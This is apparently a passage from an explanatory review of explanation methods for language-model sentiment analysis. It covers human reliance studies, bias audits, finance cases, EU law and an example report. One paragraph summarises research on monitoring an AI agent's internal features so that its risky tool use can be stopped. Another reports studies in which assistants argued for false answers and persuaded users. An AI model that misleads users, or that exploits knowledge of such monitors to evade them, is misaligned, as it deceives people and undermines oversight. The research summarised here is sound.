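More recent experiments often replace coloured words with explanations written by a language model. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), such explanations made people rely more on the model's predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the predictions were fairly good at relying on them more when they were right. Explanations made people less able to tell right predictions from wrong ones. According to the paper, this agrees with a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, in which explanations based on features or rules were often no more helpful than the prediction alone.

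A trade-press report, iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a similar result from a more practical setting, in which evaluators screened real entries to a social impact competition run through MIT Solve. A language model's recommendations improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation made them follow the advice more often and made them less likely to challenge wrong advice, but it did not improve their decisions.

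Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a clear exception. They gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. To correct a wrong answer, a student had to reject it and pick the right option.

| Shown with the model's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
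|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's own explanations improved both parts of calibrated reliance, and only the students who saw them scored above the model's 60%. These students still left more than half of the model's wrong answers uncorrected. A written argument about a logic question can help whether or not it reflects the model's computation, because a reader can check each step against the text. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study, which limited them to two sentences, so they may have given readers less to check.

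The same approach did not work on visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues asked 100 students to find the missing picture in a pattern. The model was again right on 60% of the puzzles. Students alone solved 24.6%, and students who saw the model's answers solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Written explanations, probabilities and heat maps made no significant difference. The heat maps coloured each part of a picture by how much the model's score changed when the software blacked it out, much like leave-one-out for words. Students who saw written explanations accepted 84.2% of the right answers but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones. Students who saw probabilities corrected the largest share, 37.5%, but the differences between groups were not quite significant.

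In another experiment with such puzzles, 27 students answered first alone, then after seeing the model's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. After they saw the model's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, and their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

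In an earlier abstract, Cohen and colleagues called ratings of trust, confidence and clarity "poor predictors" of how well people perform with a model. The revised abstract no longer makes that claim, and the LSAT results do not support it, since the highest-rated explanations also led to the best decisions. It is safer to conclude that ratings agree with performance only some of the time, so researchers have to measure both.

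Each group had only 20 students, and the logic questions and puzzles differed in several ways, including the model used. None of these newer studies tests sentiment labels. A film review is text, like an LSAT question, but its sentiment label usually does not depend on a chain of argument that a reader could check.

Experience with a model's mistakes gives people some protection against being misled by it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered scientific reasoning questions with help from language models, some of which argued for false answers. Feedback on the correct answers made people more careful, but an unhelpful assistant still persuaded them 61% of the time after four consistent errors. Users of a sentiment tool rarely get feedback on the correct label for each review.

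### Where highlights help

The best-supported advantage of highlights is that they direct people to the parts of a text worth checking. In a study by Seo and colleagues, people found a model's errors much faster with an attention display than without one. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, some participants mentioned in their comments that they used the highlights. Of these, 27% for beer reviews and 32% for book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster, but the researchers did not compare reading times.

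About 17% of participants who mentioned the highlights used them to check the model's advice. One became cautious after noticing that the model sometimes focused on the wrong points. Checking the model this way works best when the relevant evidence is next to the highlighted word. If a model labels "not good" positive and the map highlights only "good", a reader can see the mistake. In a long review, the decisive complaint may be several paragraphs away from the highlighted praise, and someone who reads only the highlighted words will miss it.

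Highlights can also reveal an obvious shortcut, such as the use of gender in the study by Pruthi and colleagues. This works only if the map marks the word that the model used and the reader recognises that the word should not matter. Most people would find "February" suspicious in a film review, but they might not question an actor's name. A reader can also easily discount a strange highlight instead of investigating it, like the participant who gave the red full stop a low rating.

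When people see the highlights may matter as much as how the highlights are displayed. Bansal and colleagues point out that people who see the model's label and highlights first have little chance to form an independent opinion, and suggest asking for the person's own label before showing the model's. In the three-step experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who disagreed with the model adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, but only 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. Resisting the model helps only if the person's own answer is right. Asking people to read and label each review first also eliminates most of the time savings that highlights could provide.

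## Using attributions with clients, managers, auditors and regulators

In most experiments on reliance, people only had to accept or reject a label. At work, people want explanations for different reasons, and they can answer only some of their questions with a heat map.

| Who asks | Typical question | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why did the model get this review wrong? | A method that has found planted clues in a similar model, followed by replacing the highlighted words |
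| Financial analyst | Did the news or the company's name move the score? | Scores for the same text with and without the name |
| Manager | What are customers unhappy about? | Counts of complaints by topic and a sample of reviews |
| Auditor | Does the label depend on who is speaking, or about whom? | Pairs of texts that differ only in that respect |
| Person affected by a decision | What part did the label play in the decision about me? | A description of how the organisation made the decision |

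Heat maps are most useful to developers, who want to understand the model, whereas managers want to understand their customers. If a model gives no weight to complaints about parking, its heat maps won't highlight them, however many customers complain.

### News sentiment in finance

Analysts who trade on news sentiment need to know whether a score reflects the news. *FinLLM-KG* (Iacovides, Hannibal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to score articles between −1 and +1. The model also receives four facts from the company's latest annual report, such as a partnership between Nvidia and Microsoft. To explain a score, the software removes sentences from the article in different combinations and calculates a KernelSHAP value for each sentence. It also calculates exact Shapley values for the four facts, which takes only 16 combinations.

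In the paper's example, the article scored −0.866 without the facts and +0.790 with them, so the facts' Shapley values add up to +1.656. An analyst who saw only the highlighted sentences would not know that the background facts had turned a negative score positive. The prompt includes an instruction to use the facts only as guidance, so an effect this large is worth checking.

The scores for sentences and facts have different baselines, so an analyst should not add them together. The baseline for the facts is the prompt without them. The baseline for the sentences is a prompt that keeps the facts but has an empty article, and Iacovides and colleagues assign this prompt a score of zero. If the model would actually score it +0.5, the method wrongly credits that 0.5 to the sentences.

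Adding the facts raised simulated returns between 2015 and 2021 from 275% to 330%, before trading costs. The higher returns are a reason to use the facts, but they are not a test of the explanations. The paper reports no study of whether the explanations helped analysts.

### Sensitivity to company names

Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, measured the effect of a company's name directly. They asked seven models to rate passages from Japanese earnings reports from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), with and without the company's name in the instruction. They defined bias as

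β = score with the name − score without the name

The table gives percentages calculated from their counts. It omits the seventh model, Qwen2-7B, which gave a usable pair of scores for fewer than a fifth of the passages.

| Model | Name raised the score | Name lowered the score | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 4.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 15.7% | 16.9% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 8.8% | 83.7% |
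| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.3% | 4.2% | 88.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 4.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.0% | 16.2% | 80.7% |

Most changes were by a single point. The name raised GPT-4o's scores more often than it lowered them, while the reverse was true for Claude 3 Haiku, so a finding about one model may not apply to another. The experiment does not completely isolate the name, because the two instructions differ slightly in other words and the paper's sample passage mentions Nissan. The paper also does not report how often a score changes when the same prompt runs twice, so some of the changes may be random. All of these models are now several generations old.

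A change in the score is not necessarily an error, because the name can help a model interpret the text. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that lays off 10,000 people. This is bad news at a struggling retailer but may be a sign of good cost control at a profitable technology company. If software replaces the name and the number with placeholders, the model can no longer tell the two cases apart.

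To test this, Wu and colleagues used transcripts of earnings calls held after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended, so that data could not include what happened next. The model predicted credit-rating downgrades better from the original transcripts than from anonymised ones. Without names and numbers, it sometimes cited different passages as evidence, and sometimes cited the same passage but assessed the risk differently. Wu and colleagues attribute about 59% of the loss in predictive power to the changed assessments, so part of a name's effect comes from its interaction with other words.

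### Customer feedback

The clearest example involving customer feedback is the case study by Seo and colleagues, in which public relations practitioners used an attention display to improve a prompt for Amazon reviews. They were doing a developer's job and could check the result by measuring accuracy.

A manager is more likely to want a summary of thousands of reviews, and averaging word scores can hide what customers think. Suppose "cheap" scores +1.5 in 100 reviews that praise the price and −1.5 in 100 that criticise the quality. The word's average score is zero, although it matters in all 200 reviews. Averaging positive and negative scores separately would show the split, but the manager would still have to read some reviews to learn what customers meant.

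Companies that sell customer-service software often claim that explanations build trust. In an opinion piece in Verdict, the chief legal officer of Zendesk, one of these companies, cites the company's own research, in which 87% of customer-experience leaders agreed that transparency would be non-negotiable for customer-facing AI within two years. Of those in the UK, 72% called it very important or mission-critical that AI can show its reasoning. These figures reflect what managers say they want and are not evidence that the explanations are accurate or that they increase customers' trust in a company.

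### Audits for identity terms and dialect

An auditor can test for bias by changing a word that should not matter and checking whether the label changes. *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models* (Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis, 2026) applied this test to 16,969 financial sentences, changing terms for gender, race or physical characteristics to create 125,161 pairs. Changing one attribute altered the label in about 0.6% of pairs for three fine-tuned encoders, compared with 4.0% for FinMA and 6.1% for FinGPT, both 7-billion-parameter decoders.

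These rates may overstate the bias because some of the changes affect the meaning. Replacing "he" with "she" should not alter the sentiment of financial news, but replacing "CEO" with "Assistant" may. An auditor could add a comparison with harmless changes, such as one common surname for another, to see how often labels change when the meaning does not. Two of the encoders also have identical rates in every column. That would be a surprising coincidence for two different models, so it is worth checking before anyone relies on the figures.

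Counting only changed labels misses smaller shifts in the margin, which can help an auditor decide what to test. Hadj Kacem and colleagues ranked the pairs by how much the change moved the probabilities of a small encoder, DistilRoBERTa. The top 20% of pairs contained 73% of those that changed FinMA's label, so an auditor could find most of the label changes with far fewer calls to the expensive model.

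Audits can also cover companies and public figures. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) reports that models favour Western companies and penalise defence and pharmaceutical firms, with more bias in larger models. Nakagawa and colleagues, however, found that company names generally had less effect on more capable models. An auditor should therefore test the model in question rather than assume that a newer or larger one is fairer.

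Token attribution can help find predictions that depend on identity terms. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested this on hate speech detection. For each text, they measured how much the model's probability changed when they replaced the identity term with terms for other groups:

Unfairness = | p(original text) − average p(texts with other groups' terms) |

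Wang and colleagues then checked whether 16 variants of attribution methods gave identity terms higher scores in texts where this number was large. Leave-one-out worked best for BERT. For Qwen3-4B, a prompted decoder, the best variants used the length of a vector, as saliency does. Variants that averaged the numbers in the vector did much worse, which Wang and colleagues think is because they have to get the direction of each word's effect right. An auditor who only wants to know whether an identity term matters doesn't need to know the direction.

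The methods that were best at finding biased predictions were not necessarily the most faithful, and attribution scores were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. The replacement test is more direct if the auditor already knows which terms to check. A heat map can reveal terms that nobody thought to check, such as an actor's name.

Dialect is harder to audit because it affects spelling, grammar and vocabulary throughout a text, so an auditor can't test for its effect by replacing a single word. Researchers instead compare a text in dialect with a version in the standard language. But *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that one widely used set of such pairs also changes the formality of the texts, which could affect the result. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that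 models linked dialect speakers to negative traits, usually more strongly when the prompt named the dialect than when it contained dialect text. Neither paper tests sentiment labels, but both give auditors reason to test whether dialect affects them.

### Internal signals at Barclays

Two analysts at Barclays, Tatsat and Shater (2025), used sparse autoencoders in *Beyond the Black Box*. These networks split a model's internal vector into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. When the analysts artificially increased a feature related to credit risk in Gemma-2B, the number of "very positive" financial statements the model labelled correctly rose from 654 to 953. They report no comparison with an unrelated feature, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on the topic.

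Tatsat and Shater (2026), in a later paper whose main title is also *Beyond the Black Box*, propose reading a model's internal features just before an AI agent uses an external tool, so that a monitor can stop a risky action. They tested this on two open models, but not on sentiment decisions. The full internal vectors gave better predictions than the separate features, but Tatsat and Shater preferred the features because an auditor can inspect them. When they switched off important features, they checked the effect on the monitor but not on the agent's actions.

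Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, introduce a podcast in which the two analysts discuss their monitoring method. None of these sources shows that Barclays uses the method in its own systems, and according to the 2025 paper, such techniques are not yet widely used in finance.

### Kancharla's advice to industry

In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) recommends integrated gradients to companies after comparing it with attention rollout and SHAP on a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on SST-2. Integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", while rollout often highlighted the classification token and punctuation. Kancharla credits integrated gradients with "high faithfulness".

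However, it defines faithfulness as the extent to which the highlighted words "plausibly influence the model's prediction", and the author judged this by looking at the maps, which measures plausibility. The author did not run a deletion test or plant a clue, even though integrated gradients had often missed planted tokens in tests by Bastings and colleagues.

The comparison of stability also favours integrated gradients. With a fixed baseline and number of steps, the method gives practically the same result on every run over the same text, whether or not that result is faithful. More samples would make KernelSHAP's results more stable. Kancharla also had to adapt SHAP's input format, which may have contributed to the noise in its maps.

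The paper acknowledges that intuitive explanations may not reflect a model's reasoning, and it advises readers to treat them as diagnostic aids. Its results support the narrower claim that integrated gradients can produce readable maps of short reviews. A company would still need to test whether those maps are accurate for its own model.

### What EU law requires

Sentiment analysis that uses only the words of a text is generally not emotion recognition under the EU AI Act. Article 3(39) limits that term to systems that infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 on prohibited AI practices exclude the analysis of written text from this definition but include the analysis of how a person types. A system that analyses a caller's tone of voice can also meet the definition, even if one that analyses a transcript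 of the same call does not.

Text-only sentiment analysis may still count as high-risk because of how an organisation uses it. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include evaluating workers' performance, so scoring call-centre staff by the sentiment of their chats could be covered. Sorting hotel reviews or trading on news sentiment normally would not be.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in certain decisions about them. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation also has to explain the main elements of the decision, so a heat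 map alone would not be enough. A dismissed worker would need to know how much the sentiment scores counted and what else the employer considered.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it is less clear whether people can rely on it before those dates.

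### An example report on one review

Suppose a hotel manager asks why a model labelled the review "Lovely room, but the staff were not helpful" negative. The developer has access to the model's weights and could send this report, in which all figures are invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label and confidence | Negative, 77%. On 200 other reviews with similar confidence, the model was right 71% of the time. |
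| Target explained | The polarity margin, which is −1.2 |
| Method and baseline | Integrated gradients. The baseline replaces the review with zero vectors, keeps the instruction and has a margin of −0.4. |
| Scores | "not" −2.4, "Lovely" +2.1, "but" −0.6, "helpful" +0.3, all other tokens −0.2 in total |
| Deletion check | Without "not", the margin is +2.8 and the label becomes positive. Without "the", the margin is −1.1 and the label stays negative. |
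| Second method | Exact Shapley values, from all 256 combinations of the eight words, also rank "not" and "Lovely" highest, with the same signs. They give "helpful" −0.4 instead of +0.3. |
| What the map does not show | How "not" and "helpful" work together, whether the label is right, or what the staff did wrong |

The scores add up to −0.8, the difference between the two margins, so the calculation is complete. The developer should leave "helpful" uncoloured in the heat map because the two methods disagree about its sign. A short summary would be enough for the manager: "The model labelled this review negative mainly because of the word 'not'. Without it, the label would have been positive."

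If the hotel used a closed model that returned only labels, the report would instead give the share of repeated calls that returned "negative", with and without the word "not", and the number of calls made in each case.
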